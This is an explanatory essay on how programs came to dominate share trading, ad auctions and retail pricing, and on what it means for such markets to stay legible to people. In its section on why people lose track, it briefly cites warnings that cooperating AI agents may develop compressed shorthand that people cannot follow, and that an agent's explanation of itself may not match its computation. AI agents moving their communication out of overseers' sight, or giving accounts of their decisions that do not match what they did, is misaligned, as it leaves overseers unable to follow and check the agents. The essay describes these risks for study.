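# Markets run by machines and the loss of human legibility

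## How machines came to run trading, advertising and pricing

In share trading and online advertising, computer programs now send most of the orders and bids, and other programs usually respond. In retail, software sets a growing number of prices. People own these programs, choose their aims and take the profits or losses, but they take no part in the individual deals, which are too fast and too numerous. It is therefore uncertain how legible these markets are, meaning how well people can find out what happened in them, explain why, and predict how they would respond to a change.

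About 750,000 US shares, worth some $47 million, change hands every second, if the daily averages in *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), by the exchange operator Cboe, are spread evenly over the six and a half hours of the main session. In one of those trades, a program at a fund's broker might send an order to buy 100 shares in a retailer at a price posted by a trading firm's program, and the exchange's own program matches the two. In the same second, someone opens a news site on a phone, and a dozen programs bid for the ad space under the headline before the page finishes loading. On an online marketplace, a seller's software detects that a rival has cut the price of a kettle to $24.99 and sets its own price at $24.98.

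No person saw the share order matched with a sell order, read the losing bids for the ad space, or chose the kettle's new price. The fund manager will get an average purchase price at the end of the day, and the advertiser will get a weekly total. The kettle seller may notice nothing unless sales fall.

### Shares

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, a list of what people and firms are currently willing to buy or sell in one share, and at what price. An order to buy is a bid and an order to sell is an offer. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

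| Shares wanted | Bid | Offer | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $99.98 | $100.02 | 400 |
| 300 | $99.97 | $100.03 | 800 |

The gap between the best bid and the best offer, here four cents, is the spread. A trade happens only when someone stops waiting and accepts a price already on the list. Suppose a buyer asks for 600 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange's matching program starts with the cheapest offer and works upward, filling the order with 400 shares at $100.02 and then 200 at $100.03. (Where several sellers have posted the same price, the earliest usually sells first.) The best offer is now $100.03, so the purchase has raised the price by a cent. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $100.02, the price would not have moved. Traders call a market liquid when a large order can go through quickly without moving the price much.

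Someone has to supply the waiting orders, because ordinary buyers and sellers do not arrive at the same moment in equal numbers. A market maker is a firm that keeps both a bid and an offer posted through the day. If it buys 100 shares at $99.98 and sells them at $100.02, it earns $4. It loses money when it trades with someone who has better information, such as a buyer who has worked out that good news is coming and takes the offer at $100.02 just before the price rises to $101. It also ends up holding shares it did not want when sellers outnumber buyers. The spread has to cover both risks, so it is wider where trading is thin. *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), published by Virtu, itself a large market maker, gives a median spread of 6.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for S&P 500 companies in April 2026, excluding the first and last half hour of the day. That is 6.4 cents on a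 $100 share. The median for the smaller companies of the Russell 2000 index was 21.4 basis points.

For most of the twentieth century, people traded shares by voice and hand. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a member of the exchange who kept the order book, matched incoming orders, and had a duty to trade on his own account when buyers or sellers were missing. He could see the people in front of him. In an article in The Conversation around 2020, a researcher who had spent years interviewing traders and programmers wrote that a grimace or an anxious tone on the floor could make the difference between wealth and disaster. Traders knew one another and often met after work. Algorithms trade anonymously, and nobody who receives an order can tell whether a person or a machine sent it.

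US stock trading became automated in stages. Nasdaq opened in 1971 as an electronic display of dealers' quotes, and in the 1990s new electronic venues began to match orders without a dealer in between. In 2001 US exchanges finished moving from fractions of a dollar to cents. The smallest possible spread fell from 6.25 cents, a sixteenth of a dollar, to one cent, and the market maker's profit on each share fell with it. With such small margins, a firm needed a very large number of trades at very little cost each, which favored programs over salaried traders. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation NMS, which in effect barred trades at prices worse than those displayed at another venue, provided that venue could fill orders automatically. Slow, manual floors lost business as a result.

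By 2008 the technology chief of Lime Brokerage, a broker for fast traders, was sketching a firm in which automation would replace nearly everything floor traders did. A designer who worked there described this to the futurist Brian David Johnson in *A “Futurehunter” Examines the Dangers of Stock Trading* (2013). In August 2010 the NYSE opened a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, some 30 miles from Wall Street, and rented space in it to trading firms. A shorter cable gave a firm's orders an earlier place in the queue. The Wall Street floor stayed open, but most trading no longer took place there.

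Market makers had the strongest reasons to automate. A program can quote thousands of shares, far more than the handful a person can watch. It can also withdraw or change every quote within a fraction of a second of news, before a better-informed trader can deal at the old price. As a result, most messages that reach an exchange place, change or cancel orders that never trade. According to *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026), the NYSE recently processed more than one trillion messages in a single day, for the third time in its history. Over a six-and-a-half-hour session, that would average more than 40 million a second. High-frequency traders (HFTs), many of them market makers, took automation furthest. Their programs trade large volumes in fractions of a second and hold small positions for short times.

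Investors who keep their shares for years also automated their trading, but to stop their own large orders from moving the price. If a pension fund tried to buy a million shares at once, it would drive the price up, so its broker's program splits the order into thousands of pieces and sends them to the market over hours or days. Going into 2026, institutional investors' trading desks ran nearly 40% of their flow through algorithms, and 36% of desks had an "algo wheel", which automates the choice of which broker's algorithm gets the order, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich. Splitting orders has made trades smaller, even on the private venues that brokers and other firms run outside the exchanges, which used to specialise in large blocks. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025), by a market-structure specialist at the broker Liquidnet, reports that the average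 trade on these venues had dropped below 100 shares by the second quarter of 2023.

There is no good single figure for how much of this trading is automated. O'Connor put market makers and HFTs at about 45% of US share volume in 2025, but the other 55% also includes automated trading, such as the sliced orders of pension funds. The Conversation had put HFTs at more than half of the volume in shares and futures around 2020. For Europe, CMS's *ESMA: High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), a law firm's note on the regulator's first study of HFT, reports a share of 24% to 43% of the value traded in May 2013, depending on the method of counting, in a sample of 100 shares from nine countries. Differences among these figures mostly reflect different definitions rather than change over time.

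In India, algorithms account for over half of share trading volume on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* (2025). Their share has grown fourfold in a decade, which experts cited in the article attribute to trading firms with the capital and equipment for fast strategies. Among India's small investors, the use of algorithms is still below 10%.

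The public order book is also only part of the US market. In 2025, 50.6% of share volume traded away from the exchanges, by Cboe's figures. In February 2026 the three biggest exchange groups, the owners of the NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe, together handled 45.1% of share volume, according to the industry association SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics* (2026). Much of the rest comes from small investors, whose brokers pass their orders to a trading firm and collect a fee from it. A rating agency linked 27% of US share volume in 2025 to such payments, Investment Executive reported, and observed that algorithmic trading firms handle more and more of these orders, so machines trade off the exchanges too. Europe keeps more of its trading on the order book, which made up around 75–80% of share volume from 2022 to 2025, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026).

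Other parts of finance are less automated than share trading. In October 2026, 61% of trading volume in US government bonds was electronic, a two-year high (Jakubowski, 2026, *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge*). Not all of that volume was necessarily automated, because "electronic" also covers a person clicking on a dealer's quote.

### Advertising slots

Selling an ad slot on a news site involves five parties. The publisher owns the site, and an advertiser, such as a maker of saucepans, wants to reach likely buyers. Between them are a selling platform that acts for publishers (a supply-side platform), an exchange that holds the auction, and a buying platform that acts for advertisers (a demand-side platform). One company may well run more than one of these businesses. Auctioning a single slot while the page loads is called real-time bidding.

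The auction begins when code in the page reports an empty slot to the selling platform, which adds the publisher's conditions, such as a minimum price or a ban on gambling advertisements. The exchange then sends a bid request to many buying platforms at once. The request is a small data file with the size of the slot, the address of the page, the type of phone, a rough location and, where the law and the phone's settings permit, an identifier that links the reader to earlier browsing.

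A buying platform has around a tenth of a second to reply. Its program discards the campaigns that do not fit the reader or the page and values the slot for each of the rest. Suppose the saucepan maker earns $40 on a sale, and the platform's statistical model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the advertisement will cause this reader to buy. Showing it once is then worth $40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 cents. Advertisers quote prices per thousand showings, so they would call this $4.

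The program's bid depends on the rules of the auction. Exchanges used to charge the winner the second-highest bid, so an advertiser could safely bid the full $4. By about 2019 most had switched to charging winners their own bid. An advertiser that wins at $4 now gains nothing, so buying platforms bid below value, by an amount that depends on what rival programs are likely to do. If a bid of $3 wins half the time, the expected gain is 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents per thousand showings. If $3.50 wins four times in five, the expected gain is 0.8 × $0.50, or 40 cents, so the program bids $3. If that is the highest bid, the saucepan ad appears on the phone and the publisher receives that rate minus the fees of the companies in between.

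Some of these auctions are open to any buyer. In others, a publisher or a small group of publishers invites selected buyers to bid. The research firm EMARKETER uses this distinction in its forecasts.

Web advertising began without this machinery. In the 1990s salespeople sold banners and whole home pages by negotiation, much as magazines sold pages. Amanda Richman, now at Microsoft, recalls in IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), the US industry's yearly count, that Coca-Cola's entire annual digital budget at one agency was $1 million. Publishers had far more slots than their staff could sell this way, and advertisers wanted to pay for particular readers wherever they were. The same slot may be worth $4 for one visitor and 40 cents for the next, and only a program can price each showing separately. Richman calls the change a wake-up call for an industry that had dealt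 person to person.

IAB and PwC put US revenue from programmatic advertising, which machines buy and sell, at $162.4 billion in 2025. Excluding search, advertising sold in other ways brought in $18.0 billion, so machines handled about 90% of the non-search total. That share was 89% in 2021 and fell to 84% in 2023 before recovering, which suggests that most of the market had switched to machines some years ago.

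That 90% covers more than auctions. IAB and PwC also count deals in which a buyer and a publisher agree on a price beforehand and leave only the delivery to software, as well as the self-service systems through which companies sell space on their own sites. But the figure leaves out search advertising, worth another $114.2 billion, most of which search engines sell through their own automated auctions.

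### Prices in shops

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends a seller's prices. The simplest kind follows rules that a person wrote. The kettle seller's rule might be to charge one cent less than the cheapest rival with good reviews, but never less than cost plus 10%. The software checks rivals' prices every few minutes and applies the rule. The seller can read the rule and work out in advance what the software will do if the rival charges $22.

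Another common type of program estimates from past sales how demand depends on price, then picks the price with the highest profit. If an item costs the shop $10 and the program estimates daily sales of 100 at $20, 90 at $22 and 70 at $24, the daily profits would be $1,000, $1,080 and $980, so the program charges $22. The owner can still follow this reasoning if given the demand estimates, but those may come from a model with thousands of inputs, including the weather, the stock in the warehouse and sometimes the customer's identity.

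A further step is to drop the model of demand and let the program learn by trial and error. Economists who simulate such markets often use a method by the name of Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a score Q(s, p) for every price p it might charge in every situation s, where the situation could be the prices that all sellers charged last time. It mostly charges the price with the best score and now and then tries another at random. After each round it updates the score of the price it used:

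Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new result overrides the old score. The last term is the best score available in the next situation s′, and δ sets how much that score counts relative to profit today. Prices that lead to good profits, immediately or later, gain higher scores, so the program chooses them more often. The pricing policy is whatever the table contains after many thousands of rounds, and nobody wrote it in advance. The responses of other sellers' programs help shape it.

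A single vendor runs shared pricing software for many sellers in the same market, such as landlords in one city or hotels in one resort, so competitors get advice from the same source. Clients send in data on their own bookings and prices. The vendor's program, which may follow rules or learn, combines these data with information about the market and gives each client a recommendation that it can accept or override.

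Airlines were early adopters of automated pricing. In the 1980s their computers began to open and close cheap fare classes as the seats on each flight sold. Online shops followed once they could collect rivals' prices automatically and change their own at no cost, whereas supermarkets needed staff to replace paper labels. A shop with 50,000 products cannot have people reconsider every price each day, and shops also hoped that automation would improve their margins.

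Pricing is harder to measure than trading or advertising, because no exchange records the decisions and firms do not report how they make them. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, Jonathan Adams, Zheng Liu and Sydney Miller instead counted job advertisements that mention pricing and ask for skills such as machine learning. The share of pricing jobs asking for such skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, while pricing jobs overall fell by more than a third as a share of all jobs. Larger firms were much more likely to adopt AI pricing, perhaps because the systems cost a lot to set up. A one-percentage-point rise in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with growth of over 1% in its sales and 0.3% in its markups over the period, but we can't tell from this correlation whether the software caused the growth or growing firms bought the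 software.

Job advertisements measure the use of AI in pricing only indirectly. The company with the most AI pricing vacancies was Deloitte, a consultancy, which presumably wanted many of those people to work on its clients' prices. A small merchant who rents a repricing tool hires nobody and so isn't counted. Surveys suffer from loose categories. The consulting firm BRG's *AI Industry Spotlight Series* (2025) reports that 54% of North American retailers use AI for "merchandising strategy and pricing", which also covers decisions about what to stock. For sales between businesses, McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* draws on a November 2025 survey of 419 respondents. Generative AI was established in their pricing work, but use of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task with delegated authority, was generally under 10%. Respondents expected it to reach roughly 20–45% in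 the near future, depending on the activity. Nobody outside the firms can say what share of actual price changes a program makes without a person's approval.

These changes have not necessarily made people worse off. An investor can buy shares in a large company for a few hundredths of a percent above the midpoint between the quoted buying and selling prices, without knowing who or what is selling. Few customers understood the specialist's trade either, but somebody could ask the specialist why a price had jumped, and the person who sold the advertising space on a magazine's back page knew who had bought it and for how much. What do people lose when nobody can follow such a market any longer, and does the loss matter?

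## When machines dominate a market

Machines dominate a market when people could not take over if the machines were switched off. If every trading firm switched off its programs, the share market would lose almost all its quotes, and too few people would remain who could post new ones. A shopkeeper who uses a repricing tool also relies on automation, but can switch it off and go back to setting prices by hand.

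### Three tests

Machines dominate a market when programs make most of the decisions, react faster than people can, and do work that people could not take over at short notice. A market where people could still take over is automated but not dominated by machines, no matter how many of its decisions software makes.

The share of decisions made by machines depends on what counts as a decision. When a broker's program splits up a fund's order, the fund manager makes one decision and the program makes thousands. It makes sense to count the program's choices, because they move the price from moment to moment. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites a textbook estimate that algorithmic traders handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. That is about twice O'Connor's figure for market makers and HFTs, because it also includes brokers' programs.

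A person needs about a second to notice a warning and act on it. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to see that her king is in checkmate, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012). But people can sometimes still intervene when a machine reacts faster than they do. A thermostat reacts sooner than anyone in the house, but the room takes an hour to cool, so they have plenty of time to turn the dial.

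People can switch off trading machines more easily than they can take over from them. An exchange's staff can halt trading, but then nobody can buy or sell there. To keep the market going by hand, the exchange would need many trained people, with screens and procedures designed for them. The effect of a shutdown also depends on its scale. A single trading firm can stop for the day without investors noticing, because its rivals keep quoting prices.

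| | Programs make most decisions | Too fast for people | People could not take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading venue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a stoppage does less harm |
| Shop with a repricer | Yes | Rarely | Only with a very large catalog |
| Aircraft on autopilot | Yes, for most of the flight | Sometimes | No |

The advertising exchange passes all three tests, since no salesperson could value a slot in a tenth of a second. If the auctions stopped, though, a publisher could fill the slots with ads for its own subscriptions while its staff phoned advertisers to arrange fixed deals. The publisher would lose income, but readers would hardly notice.

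The tests give different results for the shop. The repricer sets every price, but it checks rivals only every few minutes, and a seller with forty kettles and toasters could go back to pricing by hand in an afternoon. A shop with 50,000 products could not, but it could keep yesterday's prices and continue selling for days. A market maker can't do that, because an outdated quote on an exchange loses money almost at once.

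An autopilot makes most of the steering corrections on a long flight, some of them faster than a pilot could. This is automation rather than dominance, because two pilots still sit at the controls and airlines pay to keep them in practice. The machine dominates in some fighter jets, which are so unstable that no pilot could keep them in the air without the flight computer. The difference depends more on how engineers designed the aircraft and what the operator pays for than on how capable the software is.

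### The race for speed

Share trading came to pass all three tests without anyone deciding that it should. Firms automated to save money. They had little reason to keep traders in reserve, because those traders would draw salaries every year and earn the firm nothing extra on a normal day, and one firm's reserve could not have kept the whole market going.

Trading firms compete hardest on speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Cramton, Budish and Shim explained why, using a model in which nobody has secret information. All the firms see the same public signal at the same moment, such as a change in the price of a closely related security. The trouble arises because the exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

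Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share worth $100.00. One of them acts as market maker and quotes 100 shares at $99.98 and $100.02. Then the price of a related future jumps, and all five firms can tell that the share is now worth $100.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its stale offer at $100.02, while the other four send orders to buy at that price for a profit of 8 cents a share, or $8 in total. Traders call this sniping. Each of the five messages has a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the market maker gets sniped four times out of five. On average, it loses $6.40 per jump and each sniper gains $1.60.

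The market maker recovers the money from ordinary investors. It earns 2 cents a share, or $2, whenever one of them trades 100 shares at its quotes. If four such trades arrive for each jump, it earns $8, loses $6.40 on average and keeps $1.60, exactly what a sniper expects. No firm would gain by changing roles, so the spread stays at four cents. If *J* is the size of the jump, *k* the number of ordinary trades per jump and *h* half the spread, this balance requires

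k · h = J − h, so h = J ÷ (k + 1)

With a jump of 10 cents and four ordinary trades, *h* is 2 cents. With only two ordinary trades, it rises to 3.3 cents. The number of firms does not appear in the formula, so a sixth competitor would not narrow the spread, and the same $8 would be split among more firms.

Suppose one firm now rents a faster cable. It wins every race until the others rent the cable too, and then each firm again has a one-in-five chance. They have all spent money, and investors still pay the same spread. A firm that stays slow can still post quotes, but snipers will catch it at every jump, so at a four-cent spread it breaks even, earning $8 and losing $8. A person who needs a second to react is in the same position but has far higher costs per trade.

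The three economists tested this on a future and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index. Their prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but the correlation disappeared over a millisecond, so traders could briefly profit by buying one and selling the other. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but was just as profitable. In 2010 a private company opened a $300 million cable that cut transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Microwave towers soon provided a faster link. The economists proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second.

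We can learn little from one pair of securities about the size of the problem elsewhere. Ordinary market data do not help much, because they record only the messages that changed the order book. They omit snipers who arrive too late, so a race looks like a single trade. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained every message that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed ones. The data cover the 350 largest UK companies and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

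They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap allowed was usually under 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

For a typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK firms, there were 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A typical company's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of the races.

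A race was worth about £2 on average, and a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Spread over all the trading outside races, the profits came to about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. That matters little to a household but more to a pension fund. Investors were paying a spread of just over 3 basis points, so an exchange design without these races would have cut the cost of trading by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate that race profits total about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate is the least certain of their results, because it assumes that other countries' markets resemble London's in the autumn of 2015.

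### Price jumps too fast for people

Machines compete in these races at speeds no person can follow, but nearly all the races end with the price in a sensible place. Johnson and colleagues looked for exceptions. They searched US share prices for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and went at least ten steps in one direction without reversing. They found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes. The data ran from January 2006 to February 2011, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*, which covered the study when it appeared in a journal in 2013. The average was roughly 14 crashes and spikes per trading day across the market.

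The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size cut the frequency by the same factor. This pattern is common in financial markets, but it broke down once the sample included shorter events. The breakdown began at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the points where people drop out and only machines remain. They suggest that the threshold is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and respond to a fall as fast as they physically can.

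Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at whether the last *m* price moves were up or down and picks from 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 100 programs must share them, about six to each. Programs using the same strategy buy or sell together, and the price moves sharply. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about four times as large in such a crowded market, but only twice as large when strategies outnumber traders.

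The model fits the data, but so might others. The price records do not identify who traded, and the match with human reaction times is suggestive at best. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) proposes a more mundane cause, the rules for routing orders between exchanges. Regulation NMS, the US rule against bypassing better prices elsewhere, protects only the best price at each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each offer 100 shares at $100.02. Beyond those, B has 5,000 more at $100.03, while A has only a few small offers between $100.10 and $101. A buyer can use an intermarket sweep order to take the 100 shares at B and send the rest of the order to A. The price at A then jumps to $101, even though B still has 5,000 shares for sale at $100.03.

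Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four very volatile months in 2008 and 2010. Sweep orders accounted for 68%, and another 5% came from exchanges' own automatic routing, which can have the same effect. They could not classify the remaining 27%. In one case, on October 7, 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades involved, 57 carried the sweep-order mark.

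This weakens the crowding theory considerably. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule for crashes was unlikely to be the sole cause, because spikes were about as common as crashes. But a sweep order can push a price up as easily as down, so this symmetry does not count against sweep orders as the explanation. However, we can learn from the order type how a jump happened, but not why someone sent such an aggressive order. Golub and colleagues suspected HFTs because the events were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders, though they called this speculation.

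More recent data point to thin order books. Henrichs and colleagues found 526 such events among 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 on one day in January 2021, during a wave of frantic buying. Spreads tended to widen before an event, and the biggest jumps in quotes often came with little volume. Many events occurred just after the opening or closing bell, when traders cancel a lot of orders. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether people or programs cancel them. But they too had no data on who traded, so they cannot rule out a special role for HFTs.

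The dispute over causes doesn't affect the speed test, because the event was over before anyone could step in, whether many programs or one careless order moved the price.

### Lower trading costs

There is, however, good evidence that automation made trading cheaper. Cause is hard to show because many other things changed in the same years. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a natural experiment. Until 2003, specialists at the New York Stock Exchange published the best bid and offer by hand. The exchange then automated this step for some shares earlier than for others, which gave algorithms quicker feedback and led them to send more messages. Shares that had not yet switched served as a comparison.

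Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed after the switch because market makers lost less to better-informed traders, as one would expect if programs update old quotes sooner than people do. There was no significant effect for smaller companies, possibly because the experiment was too weak to detect one. Investors did not receive the whole benefit, since those who supplied the quotes earned more per trade than before. Hendershott and colleagues suspected that the best algorithms had few rivals at first because new ones took time and money to build.

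Averages like these can hide brief disruptions. Golub and colleagues point out that events lasting a second or so barely register in standard statistical tests, even when their effects linger. In their sample, the average spread between the best prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24% in the minute before a sudden price jump to 0.58% in the minute after.

A larger gap is that people could still take over in 2003. Specialists still worked on the floor, and a program that published quotes for them did not remove their ability to trade. The experiment therefore shows the value of automating a slow manual step in such a market. It can't show that investors also needed the microsecond races, or needed the people who could have stepped in to disappear. The timing gives some reason to doubt that they did. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come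 between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when traders still measured their speed advantages in milliseconds or more.

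## What it means for a market to be legible

People can understand a market they could not run by hand. Nobody could compete by hand in the London trading races, but Aquilina and colleagues could study them afterwards. Legibility is also a matter of degree. People can find out what happened in a market without being able to explain why or predict how it would respond to a change. Golub and colleagues, for example, could tell how most of the sudden price jumps in their sample happened, but not why.

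### Rules, interactions and outcomes

Understanding a market can mean understanding one program's rule, the interaction of many programs, or the outcome, such as a share price or a publisher's income. The rule is often the easiest to understand, since its owner can read it or test the program, but the interaction can be unclear even when the rule is clear.

Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, proved this for a very small market. Suppose two identical firms make a product at a cost of $1 a unit, and buyers spend $100 a day on it in total, whatever the price. If each firm makes *q* units, each unit sells for 100 ÷ 2*q* dollars. Every evening, each firm's program works out how much profit one more unit would have added, and changes the next day's output in proportion. An extra unit adds about 25/*q* − 1 dollars. If the program multiplies this by 80, the entire rule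 is

new q = q + 80 × (25/q − 1)

At 25 units the extra profit is zero, so firms that start there stay there and sell at $2. The table shows two other cases over a week, with both firms starting at 30 units in one and 31 in the other.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 30 | 17 | 57 | 12 | 99 | 39 | 10 | 127 |
| Output per firm | 31 | 16 | 64 | 15 | 65 | 16 | 63 | 15 |

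In the first case, the price drops from $4.91 on day 6 to 39 cents on day 7. Someone who knows the rule exactly but miscounts the starting output by one unit has no useful forecast after a week. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic. Smaller steps help, and with a multiplier below 50, outputs close to 25 would settle there. But the more firms there are, the smaller the steps that can produce chaos.

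Cheung and colleagues also found a rule, about as simple, that always settles down provided every firm is too small to influence prices. Each firm divides its spending among products in proportion to what each product earned in the previous round. Nobody could tell which of the two rules was stable just by reading them.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studied players who learn from experience in games with random payoffs and many possible actions. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which play settled down shrank to zero. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) found that even two players can behave in an effectively random way if they have enough possible moves. These results show that a regulator could inspect every program in a market and still be unable to predict what the programs would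 do together. Real markets are not random games, because costs and customers' budgets limit prices, so the results do not establish that most markets are chaotic.

The outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the interaction that produces it. An investor can be fairly sure that tomorrow's spread on a large company's shares will be a few hundredths of a percent, without following a single message. But the investor is relying on past regularity, which would be little use for predicting the spread if the exchange replaced continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second.

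The same gap can exist within a single AI agent. According to *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), current methods can explain why an agent chose a particular action, but not why a long series of actions ended in failure.

### Why people lose track

Markets become illegible through speed, volume, concealment, or decision rules that do not translate into human concepts. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

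Speed alone is the least serious obstacle to understanding. It stops people from intervening, but researchers can spend months studying an event that lasted a millisecond if someone has kept the records.

Volume is harder to deal with. At one message a second, a person would need about 70 years to read the 2.2 billion messages the London researchers obtained. They had to use software to analyze them, which meant deciding beforehand what would count as a race. Researchers who work this way can easily miss a pattern that nobody thought to define.

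Participants also conceal things on purpose. A pension fund splits its order so nobody can see how much it wants to buy, and a vendor of pricing software keeps its formula from competitors. Such secrecy often has a good reason. More computing power may not overcome it, so someone needs the legal authority to demand the information.

None of these remedies works when the decision rule cannot be put into terms people understand. Engineers can record every input, intermediate value and output of a neural network and still be unable to explain adequately why it rejected a loan application. They may find out which inputs mattered, or what change would have reversed the decision, without learning how the network reached it. Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives this example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas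 City's August symposium at Jackson Hole.

People can at least question systems built on language models in plain language. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) lists this among the ways to study an agent, along with watching its behavior and intervening in its internal workings. Brunnermeier cautions that the answer is just another output of the model, so someone has to test whether it matches the computation behind the agent's decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that work together are likely to develop compressed signals and shorthand, which speed up their coordination but are hard for people to follow.

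### Records, disclosure and explanation

Legibility is broader than observability, transparency and explainability, though it is easy to confuse with them. A market is observable if someone could reconstruct what happened from existing records. It is transparent if outsiders can see those records. A program is explainable if someone can accurately say why it made a particular decision.

The London market in 2015 was observable but not fully transparent, since the public data left out the failed orders. The two firms in the example above use a fully explainable rule in a market that nobody can forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, lists auditability and legibility separately among its ten principles for managing AI agents. An agent's log can be complete and still make no sense to the person who has to read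 it.

### Legible to whom?

The political scientist James C. Scott made "legibility" a common term in the social sciences with his book *Seeing Like a State*, whose argument he summarized in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names tell locals where the road goes, but they are no use to an ambulance dispatcher because several other towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77.

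Scott argues that legibility depends on who is looking and what they need. A trading firm's engineer may recognize a rival's program from the rhythm of its orders. A regulator, like the dispatcher, lacks this familiarity and needs standard identifiers and synchronized clocks.

Scott was mostly concerned with the damage authorities do when they simplify something to make it legible. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials who wanted revenue from the royal forests sorted trees into size classes and calculated the timber yield. Their tables left out the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and firewood that villagers took from the forests. Foresters then replanted the land to suit the tables, with straight rows of a single species, all the same age. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. But they were vulnerable to disease and storms, and their growth declined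 steeply once they had exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up.

People also adapt to whatever an authority measures. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a quick way to estimate size, so peasants built houses with fewer openings. Scott says the effect on rural health lasted more than a century. A regulator of machine markets could make both mistakes. If it approved only the few pricing models its inspectors could read, the result would be a monoculture, in which a flaw in one model would affect many sellers at once.

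The economist Friedrich Hayek worried about a related loss of detail. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, though these differences may be what matters for a decision. Comparing Hayek with Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), Jacob Levy observed that Scott's planners not only lack knowledge of society but also reshape it until they can know it, often succeeding well enough for their own purposes.

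### Understanding relative to a question

Brunnermeier makes the dependence on purpose part of a formal definition. Someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if adding further correct detail would not change the answer by more than a chosen tolerance. In symbols, *M* is the person's picture of the world, *M′* is the same picture with correct detail added, *i* is a change that someone might make, and *a* is the answer. Understanding requires

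‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct *M′* and every change *i* that the question covers. The tolerance is ε.

Suppose a kettle seller wants to predict, to within five cents, what a rival will charge after the seller cuts its price. The seller believes that the rival's software always sets a price one cent below the seller's, but does not know that the rival never goes below $22. If the seller cuts to $23, it correctly predicts that the rival will charge $22.99. If it cuts to $20, it predicts $19.99, but the rival charges $22. The seller therefore understands the rival's response to small cuts but not to large ones. The seller can ignore how often the software checks the seller's page, because that does not affect the rival's price in either case.

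A picture that predicts well while nothing changes may thus fail as soon as someone changes the rules. The definition also makes every claim to understand provisional, because a single correct detail that overturns the answer would refute the claim, and nobody can prove that no such detail remains.

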